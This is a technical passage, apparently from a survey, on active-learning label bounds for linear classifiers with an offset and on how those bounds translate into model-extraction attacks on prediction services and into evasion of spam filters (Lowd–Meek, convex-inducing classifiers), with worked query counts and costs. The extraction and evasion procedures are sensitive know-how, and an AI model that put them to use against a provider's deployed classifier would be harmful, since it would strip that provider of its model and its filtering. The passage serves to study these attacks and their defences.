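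Dasgupta's splitting index measures how well queries can divide the candidates. It considers any collection of pairs of classifiers in which the two members of each pair differ on at least a share ε of the points. A query splits the collection well if either answer would rule out at least one member of each pair in a large fraction ρ of the collection. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the index separates how much a query reveals, ρ, from the probability τ that the data supply such a query. About d/ρ labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, some of which depend on τ. For homogeneous classifiers close to the true one, on uniform data, ρ is a constant. The version of the arcs example in the lecture slides *Active Learning* includes a candidate that labels every point plus. If we pair this candidate with each of the other 100, a plus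 answer rules out a member of only one pair, so ρ is 0.01.

The same difficulty arises when the points don't lie on a circle. Wang and Dughmi place points along a convex curve inside a square, so that a line can separate any one of them from the rest. On the worst distributions in the square, a pool-based learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while a learner that constructs its own points needs only about log(1/ε). They trace the difference to the star number, which is the size of the largest set of points where, for each point, some classifier in the class disagrees with a fixed base classifier at that point and at no other point in the set. Hanneke and Yang proved in 2015 that a pool-based learner needs only about log(1/ε) labels on every distribution if and only if the star number is finite. For linear classifiers with an offset and at least two features, it is infinite.

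An offset adds little to the number of labels needed when both classes are common. If a line cuts off a quarter of the circle, random queries find the smaller class after four labels on average, and two binary searches then locate the ends of the arc. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, cite a 2010 result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that about d^1.5·log(1/ε)/p labels suffice on uniform data, where p is the smaller class's share of the data. The factor 1/p is 4 when p is 25% and 1,000 when p is 0.1%.

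### Adding a constant feature

There is a standard trick for removing an offset. Give every point an extra feature that always equals 1, and treat t as its weight. Then

w·x + t = (w, t)·(x, 1),

so the classifier is homogeneous in d + 1 features. About (d + 1)·log(1/ε) labels ought to be enough now. But the arcs are exactly as hard to tell apart as before, because the trick changes neither the points available nor their labels.

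Adding a constant coordinate of 1 to each point removes the offset, but it violates the assumption that the data are uniform on the sphere. The points on the circle become (cos φ, sin φ, 1). Scaled to length 1, they all lie on a single ring 45 degrees above the sphere's equator. The classifiers for two opposite arcs have weight vectors 90 degrees apart. They would disagree about half of all points on uniform data, but they disagree about only 2% of the points on the ring. A classifier with a small error can therefore have a weight vector far from the correct one, and the proofs for the margin band and the perceptron don't cover this case.

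Rescaling can't give the data the zero mean and equal spread that Balcan and Long's theorem requires. The constant feature has no spread, and subtracting its mean would turn it into a column of zeros, so the classifier would need a separate offset again.

Even with a homogeneous boundary, a pool-based learner may therefore need many labels if the data are not well behaved. Sharma proves this for a distribution over three features, even though its density is smooth and symmetric about the origin. The points cluster around places on the curve (t, t², 1) and their mirror images. For each of these places, some homogeneous classifier singles it out. With 100 such places and a permitted error of 0.25%, a pool-based learner needs at least 50 labels however large its pool is, while a learner that constructs its own points needs at most eight.

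The boundary needs to pass through the middle of the data, which is not always where the mean is. Sharma considers families of distributions whose density may fall off as slowly as the distance to the power −a. If a is d + 1 or less, a tail with almost no probability can pull the mean to the edge of the bulk of the data, and a boundary through the mean may then cut off only a thin slice. On the worst of these distributions, a learner that must set the size of its pool in advance needs at least on the order of ε^(−(d−2)/d) labels, which is nearly 1/ε when d is large. If a is greater than d + 1, the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

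### Choosing from a pool of Gaussian points

Gaussian data have no such tails and no empty regions, so a large pool might be expected to make up for an offset. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that it barely does. For any learner that chooses from a pool of m Gaussian points, there is a classifier with bias p that it can't learn cheaply, even though every label is correct. Unless it requests on the order of

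d / (p·log m)

labels, ignoring factors of log(1/p), its error exceeds p/2 with probability at least 2/3. If p is slightly larger than ε, this comes to about d/(ε·log m), compared with d/ε for random labels. The natural logarithm of a million is 14 and that of a trillion is 28, so squaring the size of the pool only halves the bound.

The proof turns learning into a search for points of the rare class, here minus. Suppose a learner had reached an error of p/2. It could then query only fresh points that its classifier labels minus, and at least half of them would really be minus. About d further labels would turn up d minus points. If the classifier could be learned with few labels, d minus points could therefore also be found with few labels, so it is enough to show that finding them takes many.

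Finding the first minus point takes about 1/p labels. That point hardly helps the learner find the next one, because random Gaussian points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. With 1,000 features and a pool of a million points, the point closest in direction to the first minus point has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. If p is 1%, querying that closest point has a less than 3% chance of returning another minus. Finding a point with a cosine of 0.5 would take a pool of more than 10^60 points. Each new minus point therefore takes roughly another 1/p labels until the learner has about d of them, when their average begins to indicate the direction of w.

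The learner also collects a great many plus labels along the way, and it's harder to show that these don't help. Diakonikolas and colleagues do so by counting. Think of the learner's strategy as a tree that branches on the label of each query. If the learner finds k minus points in r queries, it must have followed one of at most (e·r/k)^k paths, where e is 2.718. Each path specifies k particular points as minus. Because these points are nearly perpendicular, a randomly chosen w gives all of them the label minus with a probability of only about p^k. The chance of success is therefore at most about

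(e·r·p/k)^k,

which is tiny until r is of the order of k/p. The argument works for k up to about d/log m. For larger k, the pool may contain some set of k points that are too far from perpendicular.

A learner can avoid the bound if its pool is exponentially large. Sharma proved that with an unlimited pool, on the order of d·log³(d)·log(d/(εδ)) labels suffice for Gaussian data. The same holds for any distribution that reaches every region of space and gives no hyperplane positive probability. The learner computes the point it would construct if it could, then waits for a point close enough to use instead. However, the 2025 bound implies that in the hardest cases, any learner using so few labels must look through about e^(1/ε) points. For ε = 0.01, that is around 10^43, ignoring constants.

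### Building queries around one rare example

For a learner that can construct points, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an efficient algorithm on Gaussian data that needs about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε)

queries, where polylog stands for some power of the logarithm. The learner pays for the search once instead of d times. The algorithm also tolerates wrong labels, wherever they fall. If the best linear classifier has an error of opt, the algorithm's error is at most a constant times opt, plus ε.

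It works roughly as follows:

1. Query random points to estimate p. If p is below a constant times ε, label everything plus and stop.
2. Query random points until one of them, x₀, returns minus.
3. Query points of the form √(1 − ρ²)·x₀ + ρz, where each z is a fresh Gaussian point and ρ is the smaller of 1/t and 1. Use the labels to get a rough estimate of w.
4. Refine the estimates of w and t with queries near the estimated boundary.

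The third step makes the two classes nearly equally common. Suppose p is 1%, so t = 2.33 and ρ = 0.43, and x₀ lies just past the boundary, with w·x₀ = −2.5. Substituting the new point into w·x + t and dividing by ρ shows that its label is the sign of w·z + 0.16. This is a linear classifier of z with the same direction w and almost no offset, and it labels 44% of the points minus instead of 1%. The learner multiplies each z by its label and averages the results to get a vector that points approximately along w. This estimate takes about d·log(1/ε) queries, whereas averaging over ordinary random points would take about d/p.

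The fourth step resembles the margin-based algorithm, except that the learner constructs the band itself. It generates Gaussian points, squeezes them into a thin slab at right angles to its estimate of w, and moves the slab until both labels are common. It then uses the labels to correct the estimate. Each round takes about d queries, up to logarithmic factors, and reduces the bound on the remaining angle by a constant factor. The slab's final position gives the offset. Because the algorithm starts with only a rough value for t, it runs these steps for a range of guesses and keeps the best result.

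With noisy labels, it matters that x₀ is a random member of the rare class, because the learner makes all its early queries near x₀. If someone else picked x₀, every label near it could be wrong. With a random x₀ and opt at most ε, the fraction of wrong labels near x₀ is at most 5ε/p with probability at least 1/2.

### When the adversary already has a rare example

An adversary may not need to search for a rare example. A spammer, for instance, usually has a message that the filter has blocked. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a small supply of random rare examples, on the order of a power of log(1/ε), removes the 1/p term and leaves d·polylog(1/ε) queries. Unless the bias is extreme, each rough estimate of w needs only one such example.

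If the labels contain no noise, the adversary can use any example of the rare class to find a point near the boundary, by binary search along the line between that example and an ordinary point. If the two are 10 units apart, 30 queries find a point b within about 10⁻⁸ of the boundary. Since w·b + t is practically zero, the label of b + z is the sign of w·z unless w·z is about as small. The adversary can therefore add b to every query and use the methods for homogeneous classifiers. With 25 features, dimension coupling then reaches a geometric error of 0.0001 in at most 528 further queries. If the model flags one input in 1,000, finding a flagged input by random queries takes 1,000 attempts on average, so already having an example cuts the total number of queries by about two thirds.

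### Points very far from the data

Without noise, an adversary who has no rare example can find one by querying points a long way out. Take a unit vector u and query the point s·u, at distance s from the origin. The label is

sign(s·(w·u) + t) = sign(w·u + t/s),

and t/s tends to zero as s grows, so distant points get the labels that a homogeneous classifier would give them. With t = 2.33 and s = 1,000, the offset affects the label only if |w·u| is below 0.00233. Querying s·u and −s·u therefore almost always gives one plus and one minus, while random Gaussian points would take about 100 queries to produce a minus. In the circle example, a query at 1,000 times the radius returns minus for about half of the 100 candidates, and seven such queries identify the arc.

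The constant-feature trick also relies on distant points. Suppose a method for d + 1 features requires the label of (z, c), but the service fixes the last feature at 1. The adversary sends z/c instead, and reverses the label if c is negative. If c is close to zero, z/c is a distant point. Dimension coupling's guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, so it still holds. For 25 features and an offset, dimension coupling needs at most 550 queries, only 22 more than without the offset.

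This shortcut is fragile because it relies on the labels of distant points. Gaussian points with 100 features have a length of about 10, and fewer than one in 10^35 is longer than 20. If every point beyond that length were labeled wrongly, distant queries would be useless, but the model's error rate would be practically unchanged. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this argument to show that with even a tiny amount of noise, a learner can't avoid a search of nearly 1/p queries.

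Restricting the inputs can have the same effect without any noise. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) treats data spread uniformly through a ball when queries must stay inside it. The learner then needs on the order of

(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1))

labels. The proof packs the edge of the ball with separate caps, any of which could be the minus region, and a query can test only one cap at a time. With three features the exponent is 0.5, so the restriction costs the adversary relatively little. With 100 features it is 0.98, and the search takes nearly 1/ε queries.

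A service that checks each feature separately gets much less protection. Suppose it accepts 100 features, each between −3 and 3, which covers almost all values in Gaussian data. An adversary can set each feature to 3 or −3 at random, which produces points of length 30, about three times the usual length. If no single weight dominates, w·x then has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, and with an offset of 2.33, about 22% of the queries return the rare class instead of 1%. To prevent this, the service would have to reject inputs of unusual length, even when each feature is within its normal range.

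## From learning bound to extraction attack: the argument and its premises

A query-synthesis learner needs labels for the points it constructs, and a deployed classifier provides them to anyone with access. An adversary can therefore run the learner against the model and obtain a copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned this idea into a definition and a short proof at USENIX Security 2020. The proof is hard to dispute, but whether it describes a practical attack depends on what the adversary knows, which inputs the service accepts, whether its answers are reliable, how it charges and monitors customers, and what the adversary wants the copy for.

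### The extraction game

The definition describes a game between an adversary and a server. The adversary knows the class of possible models, such as all homogeneous linear classifiers with d features, but not which member f* the server holds. An error function, fixed in advance, measures how far any other model is from f*. The game runs as follows:

1. The adversary chooses any input x and sends it to the server.
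2. The server returns the label f*(x) and nothing else.
3. They repeat these steps at most q times. The adversary can use earlier answers to choose the next input.
4. The adversary outputs a model and wins if its error is at most ε.

An adversary carries out an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ if it wins with probability at least γ, whichever member of the class the server holds.

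Suppose a query-synthesis learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries. The adversary runs this learner, forwards its queries to the server and outputs its result. The server returns the same labels as the learner's labeling oracle, so the adversary wins with probability at least 1 − δ after the same q queries. This holds for any class of models and any error function.

Conversely, an attack that succeeds against every model in a class is a learner for that class, so lower bounds on learning also apply to extraction. No label-only attack is guaranteed to copy every homogeneous linear classifier with fewer than about d·log(1/ε) queries. This gives the provider of a particular model little assurance, because an adversary who already has a good guess at the weights may need far fewer queries.

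For linear classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the ellipsoid method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and conclude that the attack has complexity of order d·log(1/ε) and confidence 1. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not prove this much, because their query count comes from simulations. Dimension coupling has a proof for noiseless labels that supports nearly the same conclusion.

### Nine hundred queries for 64 features

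Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets with between 13 and 64 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear support vector machine and gave the attack program only the sign of w·x for each query. The program implemented the ellipsoid method in about 50 lines of MATLAB and stopped when its estimate came within a chosen geometric error of w.

For the dataset with the most features, 64 for images of handwritten digits, the program needed 900 queries to reach a geometric error of 0.0001, an angle of about 0.006 degrees. For a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, it needed 400. Every run took less than two minutes. The experiment didn't involve paying a real service, but at Amazon's price at the time, $0.0001 per prediction, 900 queries would have cost $0.09.

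The earlier counting argument shows that 900 is close to the minimum. In a slightly sharper form, which uses the fact that the directions within ε of any one estimate make up at most a share ε^(d−1) of the sphere, it gives

q ≥ (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε) = 63 × 13.3 ≈ 840.

An attacker who queried random points would need far more labels. On uniform data, a geometric error of 0.0001 corresponds to an error rate of 0.0001/π, or about 0.003%. Dividing d by this rate gives about two million labels, ignoring constants. At Amazon's price, they would have cost about $200, so a business could have afforded even the passive attack. Choosing the queries matters more when predictions are expensive or the provider limits their number.

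The stopping rule compared the estimate with w, which a real adversary does not know. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report similar errors and query counts when the program instead stopped once its estimate was stable. An adversary could also use dimension coupling, which fixes the number of queries in advance. At most 1,134 queries are needed for 64 features and a geometric error of 0.0001, by the sharper of the two bounds given earlier for that method.

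### Services that return scores

An adversary who receives confidence scores needs far fewer queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, which adds an offset β to w·x and converts the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))).

Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion:

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)).

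Each reply therefore gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. With d + 1 suitably independent queries, the adversary can solve for all of them.

Suppose a model with two features returns a score of 0.622 for the input (0, 0). The formula gives a sum of 0.5, which must be β. A score of 0.924 for (1, 0) gives a sum of 2.5, so the first weight is 2. A score of 0.378 for (0, 1) gives −0.5, so the second weight is −1. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the adversary can send all three in one batch.

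Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models for several datasets in this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. The team also attacked Amazon's live service, using models they had trained in their own account. Copying a classifier that sorted digits into ten classes took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on, so an adversary can copy a model that was expensive to train with as few queries as a cheaper one with the same features.

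The table compares the options for a two-class linear model with 64 features. The label-only rows are for a geometric error of 0.0001.

| Access and method | Queries | Cost at $0.0001 each | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, solving equations | 65 | $0.007 | exact |
| Labels, any method | at least 840 | $0.08 | counting argument |
| Labels, ellipsoid method | 900 | $0.09 | experiment |
| Labels, dimension coupling | at most 1,134 | $0.11 | proof |
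| Labels of random points | about 2 million | about $200 | d/ε, constants dropped |

Withholding the scores raises the number of queries from 65 to 900, a factor of about 14, which is close to the log₂(1/ε) estimated earlier.

Some services also explain their decisions, which can reveal even more than a score. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, such as the extra income a loan applicant would have needed for approval. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can reveal a linear classifier completely, including its offset, if the service measures the size of a change by straight-line distance. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change points along w or directly opposite. The changed input lies on the boundary,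 which fixes the offset. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes to the features, the shortest path usually alters only one of them, and the adversary may need up to d + 1 counterfactuals. A gradient explanation gives how strongly each feature affects the output. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, one such explanation identifies the weight vector of a linear model.

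Other systems return only a decision computed from predictions, such as a delivery route chosen to minimise predicted costs. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) examines when such decisions reveal the linear model behind the predictions, up to a positive scale factor that does not affect the decisions.

### What the adversary has to know

In the game, the adversary knows the class of models from the start, but a real provider may not disclose it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying the likely classes in turn and checking each copy on inputs not used to build it. This check takes few queries. If a copy agrees with the service on 300 random inputs in a row, the adversary can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 1% of such inputs.

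In some industries, an adversary can also reasonably start by guessing that the model is linear. Otto and colleagues note that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models because their regulators emphasise explainability and transparency. The same emphasis encourages banks to explain individual decisions, and those explanations make a linear model even easier to copy.

The adversary must also know the features. In 2016, prediction services listed a model's inputs, but many transformed them before applying the model. For example, a service might subtract each feature's mean and divide by its spread. The result is still a linear function of the original features, so the adversary can learn the combined weights. Subtracting the means usually creates an offset, even if the model had none. As explained earlier, an offset requires only a few extra queries if the service accepts distant points.

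Other transformations make extraction harder. By default, Amazon's service divided each numeric feature's range into bins and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time and watching for changes in the output. This is easy when the service returns scores, but when it returns only labels, an attacker can detect an edge only where crossing it changes the label.

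Categories such as occupation become sets of yes-or-no features, which an adversary can't vary gradually, so the label-only attack of Lowd and Meek fails. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with adaptive retraining, a form of uncertainty sampling that constructs its own queries. When they could set every feature directly, it took 827 queries on average to produce copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. They saw no major difference in accuracy when they could only choose categories and the service converted them into features. An adversary who doesn't know the exact features therefore can't use some of the fastest methods, but can still extract the model.

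### Which inputs the service accepts

The proof for linear classifiers also requires the service to label any point the adversary constructs. This requirement is harder to meet when features have a limited range or take only a few values, and harder still when the service accepts a whole document or image and computes the features itself.

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a common current design in which a linear classifier takes its input from a language-model encoder. The encoder converts each text into a few hundred numbers, and the classifier's boundary is a hyperplane in the space of those numbers. A learner can easily compute a useful point in this space, but the adversary would then have to write a text that the encoder converts into that point. Without a copy of the encoder, it would be hard even to know which point a given text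 produces.

An adversary in this position can still choose from a pool of real inputs. Gaikwad tested this on a logistic regression model that returned only labels, using census-type income records with 68 features. One attack queried random records. The other, ActiveThief, queried the records for which its current copy's predictions were least certain. The table shows the share of other records to which the copy and the original gave different labels.

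| Queries | Random records | ActiveThief |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

With fewer queries than features, choosing the records hardly helped, which fits the findings of Țifrea and colleagues. With 1,000 queries, ActiveThief was almost as accurate as the random attack with 5,000. ActiveThief used 5,000 queries to reach an error of 0.02%, about six times the estimate of 840 from d·log₂(1/ε). On this dataset, restricting the adversary to real records made the attack slower but still practical.

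The evidence for text is more limited. Gaikwad ran four text tasks, but the label-only attack on them used random queries, and he assumed the attacker had the same encoder as the target.

### Truthful and stable answers

Most of the fast methods treat every answer as correct, so a single wrong label can mislead them permanently, as it does the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm. A linear model's answers are reliable unless the provider changes the model or falsifies some of them.

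Changing the model during an attack is difficult because the attack is so short. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues measured a response time of about a tenth of a second on Amazon's service. At that speed, 900 queries sent one after another take a minute and a half, and two million would take more than two days.

Retraining does make an existing copy out of date, but the adversary can start from that copy instead of from nothing. If the new weight vector lies within one degree of the old one, the counting estimate of the queries needed to get back to a geometric error of 0.0001 falls from 840 to about 470. A provider would have to change the model considerably each time to force the adversary to start again, which would probably alter the predictions honest customers receive.

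### Cheap queries from unconnected accounts

The definition measures an attack only by the number of queries it makes. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2016 that Amazon charged $0.10 for 1,000 predictions and that Google let model owners charge other users no less than $0.50. In 2020, Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed the same price for Amazon and $0.50 per 1,000 for Microsoft. These prices are old, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. At $0.10 per prediction, a thousand times Amazon's old price, 900 queries would cost $90 and two million would cost $200,000. Whether an attack was worthwhile would then depend on the choice of queries.

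The adversary also needs to compare this cost with the cost of buying predictions normally. Someone who expects to need 10,000 predictions would save money by using 900 queries to build a copy and then making predictions with it for free, but someone who needs only 500 would not.

A provider may limit the number of queries per account or look for suspicious query patterns. With a limit of 100 queries per account, an adversary needs nine accounts to send 900 queries but 20,000 accounts to send two million. A well-resourced adversary can obtain large numbers of accounts. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, which attributed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three competing laboratories using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

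This case supports both sides of the argument. The laboratories spread their queries over many accounts, but Anthropic linked the accounts to them and responded by monitoring its traffic for characteristic behaviour. However, the laboratories were trying to reproduce the abilities of a large language model, which takes far more queries than copying a linear classifier. An attack of 900 queries would hardly stand out by volume.

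The attack's queries could still stand out by their content. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that most of the points their programs constructed lay very close to the target's boundary. The provider knows where the boundary is and can check how often each customer's queries fall next to it. An adversary can hide such queries among ordinary ones, but then has to send more queries in total.

### Whether a small geometric error is enough

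Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish two aims. An adversary may want the model's parameters, and a natural measure of success is then the geometric error, the distance between the model's weight vector and the adversary's estimate of it. Or the adversary may want a substitute that makes the same predictions for free, and success then depends on how often the two models disagree on real inputs. The authors acknowledge that the geometric error sometimes has no direct relation to the error rate.

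The choice of units alone can give a copy a small geometric error but a much higher rate of disagreement with the model. Suppose a lender's model gives age in years a weight of 1 and income in dollars a weight of 0.0001, with both features measured from their averages. A copy that ignores income has a geometric error of only about 0.0001. But if ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and incomes one of $20,000, income has a fifth as much influence on the weighted sum as age does. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the copy would disagree with the model on about 6% of applicants. On uniform data, the same geometric error would give a disagreement of 0.003%.

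The adversary can avoid this problem by measuring each feature in units of its typical spread. This requires only a little knowledge of the data. In 2016, for example, the prediction service BigML published the range, mean and standard deviation of every feature its models used. Rescaling helps less when real inputs cluster near the boundary.

A better solution is to choose a different error function. The extraction game allows any measure, including the share of real inputs on which the models disagree. Hopkins and colleagues' learner keeps this error small on every distribution, but it needs a supply of real unlabelled inputs, which the original argument didn't require. With such a supply, the adversary can also check which labels it can infer from the answers so far, as the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm does, and stop once it can infer the labels of nearly all the inputs it cares about.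 Otto and colleagues give a version of this check for services that return counterfactuals.

Comparisons between attacks also depend on the error measure. On the digits data, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the Lowd–Meek attack 1,879 queries, about 30 per feature, and its final geometric error was 0.665, which corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees. Tramèr and colleagues counted differing labels on other datasets and found that the same attack was the most efficient of four once it had about 50 queries per feature, enough to search along every feature. The two tests used different data, budgets and error measures, so they don't show which attack is better in general. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), which extracts neural networks from labels alone, avoids this ambiguity by reporting label agreement on a stated distribution separately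 from the accuracy of the recovered parameters.

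## Evading a classifier takes less than copying it

A spammer wants to get one particular message past a spam filter with as few changes as possible. A copy of the filter would help, because anyone who knows the weights can calculate the smallest change that gets the message through. But most of the queries needed to make the copy would reveal details that don't affect that message.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the spammer's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The adversary starts with a base input m, such as the email that would sell the most if there were no filter. The classifier flags m as malicious, so the adversary has to change it, at a cost of

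cost(x) = c₁·|x₁ − m₁| + … + c_d·|x_d − m_d|.

The constants c₁ to c_d measure how much the adversary loses by changing each feature by one unit. A spammer, for example, would lose more by removing the product's name from a sales email than by removing most other words. The adversary also knows one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can ask for the label of any other input.

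The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any passing input. A class of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds a passing input that has a cost of at most k times this minimum. The number of queries the algorithm makes may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the weights and the two examples.

Because the adversary already has one passing input, it can evade the classifier without any queries. The queries only make the evasion cheaper.

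Unlike PAC learning, the ACRE problem has no data distribution, measures success by the adversary's cost, and doesn't require the adversary to learn the whole boundary. A copy of the classifier with low error may not help the adversary evade it at low cost. For example, if a filter passes only one input in 2,000, a copy that flags everything has an error of 0.05% but doesn't identify any input that would pass.

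### Searching along one feature at a time

Suppose a classifier flags an input when 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 6x₃ is greater than 12. The base input (3, 2, 2) has a sum of 24, so the adversary has to lower the sum by 12. Changing the three features costs 1, 2 and 5 per unit, so each unit of cost lowers the sum by 2 using the first feature, 1.5 using the second or 1.2 using the third. The adversary minimizes the total cost by lowering only the first feature, by 6, at a cost of 6. Making part of the reduction with another feature would cost more.

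With a linear classifier and a linear cost, the adversary therefore needs to know only which feature has the highest ratio of weight to cost and how far to move it. Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds out as follows:

1. Start from the flagged example and change one feature at a time to match the passing example, until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and it becomes the reference.
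2. Use binary search on the reference feature to find a passing input right next to the boundary. Then move one unit of that feature away from the boundary.
3. From there, move along each of the other features, doubling the distance until the label changes, and use binary search to find where it changed. If this is at distance t, the feature's weight is 1/t times the reference weight.
4. Pick the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Starting from m, search along it for the point where the label changes.

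In the example, let m be the flagged example and (−2, −3, 0) the passing one. The label changes when the adversary replaces the second feature, so that feature is the reference. The searches in step 3 end at distances of 1.5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the third, which gives weights in the ratio 2 : 3 : 6. Step 4 then picks the first feature.

Lowd and Meek prove that, for any ε > 0, this method finds a passing input whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. Linear classifiers with continuous features are therefore ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs.

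### Features that are present or absent

The line search fails when each feature only records whether a word is present. Even finding out whether a word matters can then be intractable. Suppose four words have weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and the filter flags emails whose weights sum to more than 12. The fourth word matters because an email containing the words with weights 3 and 9 has a sum of exactly 12, so adding the fourth word gets it flagged. If the threshold were 13, the fourth word would never change a label, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 13. Deciding whether some combination of numbers adds up to a given total is an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. Lowd and Meek use this to prove that deciding whether a feature matters is also NP-complete.

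A guarantee still holds if every change counts equally. The algorithm starts with the passing example and lists its differences from m. It undoes any change that isn't needed to pass, and replaces any two changes with one new change if the result still passes. When neither step is possible, the number of changes is at most twice the minimum.

Suppose the adversary has to lower the sum by 10 and does so with five changes worth 2.1 each. Undoing any one of them leaves a reduction of only 8.4. If two other changes worth 5 each are available, the algorithm can replace two of the small changes with one of these and still lower the sum by 11.3. In general, if some passing input needs fewer than half as many changes as the current one, that input's best change is worth more than the two weakest current changes together, so the algorithm continues.

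### Disguising spam

Lowd and Meek tested this algorithm on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, using almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. Each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate messages in the test set.

The simulated spammer started with one spam message and one legitimate message and could add or remove words from a fixed list, at a cost of 1 per word. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table gives medians for the runs that got started.

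| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
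| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No run ended with a cost more than 50% above the minimum, although the theorem allows 100%. The spammer also did well with a small part of the filter's vocabulary. With 1,000 randomly chosen words, the median attack on the maximum entropy filter took 9,000 labels. By the earlier counting argument, which assumes uniform data, copying a classifier with 290,000 features to an error of 0.1% would take at least 2.1 million.

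The table makes the attack look more reliable than it was, because it leaves out the runs in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the label. These were 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. At this stage the spammer could change only the body of the message, and other features sometimes decided the label. Among the successful runs, the longest took 6.5 million queries, and one needed 761 changed words.

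Each query meant sending an email to a test account, so even 9,000 queries would have been a lot of work by hand. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer. In this 2005 experiment, each word corresponded to one feature, but with the language-model encoders described earlier, changing a word can shift many features at once.

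### Evasion without learning the weights

The line search for continuous features estimates every weight before it chooses one feature to change. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that the adversary can skip estimating the weights, and that the classifier needn't be linear. The method requires only that one of the two classes be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the class stays inside it. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. An anomaly detector that passes everything inside a sphere has a convex passing class.

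Suppose the flagged class is convex. Under a linear cost, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around m, and each of its 2d corners differs from m in only one feature. If the classifier flags all the corners, then by convexity it flags everything in the diamond, so the minimum cost is above C. If any corner passes, the minimum is at most C. The adversary can therefore find the minimum by binary search on C.

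In the three-feature example, the passing input (−2, −3, 0) has a cost of 25. Suppose the adversary also knows that the minimum cost is at least 1. It tries the geometric mean of the two bounds, C = 5, and the classifier flags every corner. At C = 11.2, the corner that lowers the first feature passes. After five such rounds, the adversary has a passing input with a cost of 6.1 and knows that no input with a cost below 5.5 passes. It has learned almost nothing about the weights of the other two features, except that changing either one alone enough to pass would have a cost above 5.5.

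Querying every corner in each of L rounds takes up to 2dL queries. Nelson and colleagues reduce this to the order of L + √L·d. In their method, the adversary searches along one feature for about √L steps, then checks the other features at the resulting cost. If all of these checks are flagged, they confirm √L steps of progress at once. If one passes, the adversary can drop at least one feature direction from the search.

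With 100 features, initial bounds a factor of 100 apart and a target within 1% of the minimum, L is 9, and the improved method needs at most 1,409 queries. For a linear classifier, the two starting examples rule out half the directions, reducing the limit to 709. That is slightly below the minimum of 725 labels needed to copy a homogeneous linear classifier with 100 features to an error of 0.1%. The difference is much larger for convex classes in general. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal that learning the whole boundary can take a number of queries exponential in d.

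An adversary who knows only that the flagged class is convex needs at least d or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger. Fewer than d flagged points can't surround m, so a small change in some untested direction might still pass.

Evasion is much harder when only the passing class is convex, because the diamond can then touch that class between its corners. Nelson and colleagues use random walks through the passing class to look for inputs closer to the one the adversary wants. The method takes on the order of d rounds of about d random points each, and each point takes about d³ steps. The total of about d⁵ queries is polynomial, but it reaches 10 billion with 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

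### When the cost is a straight-line distance

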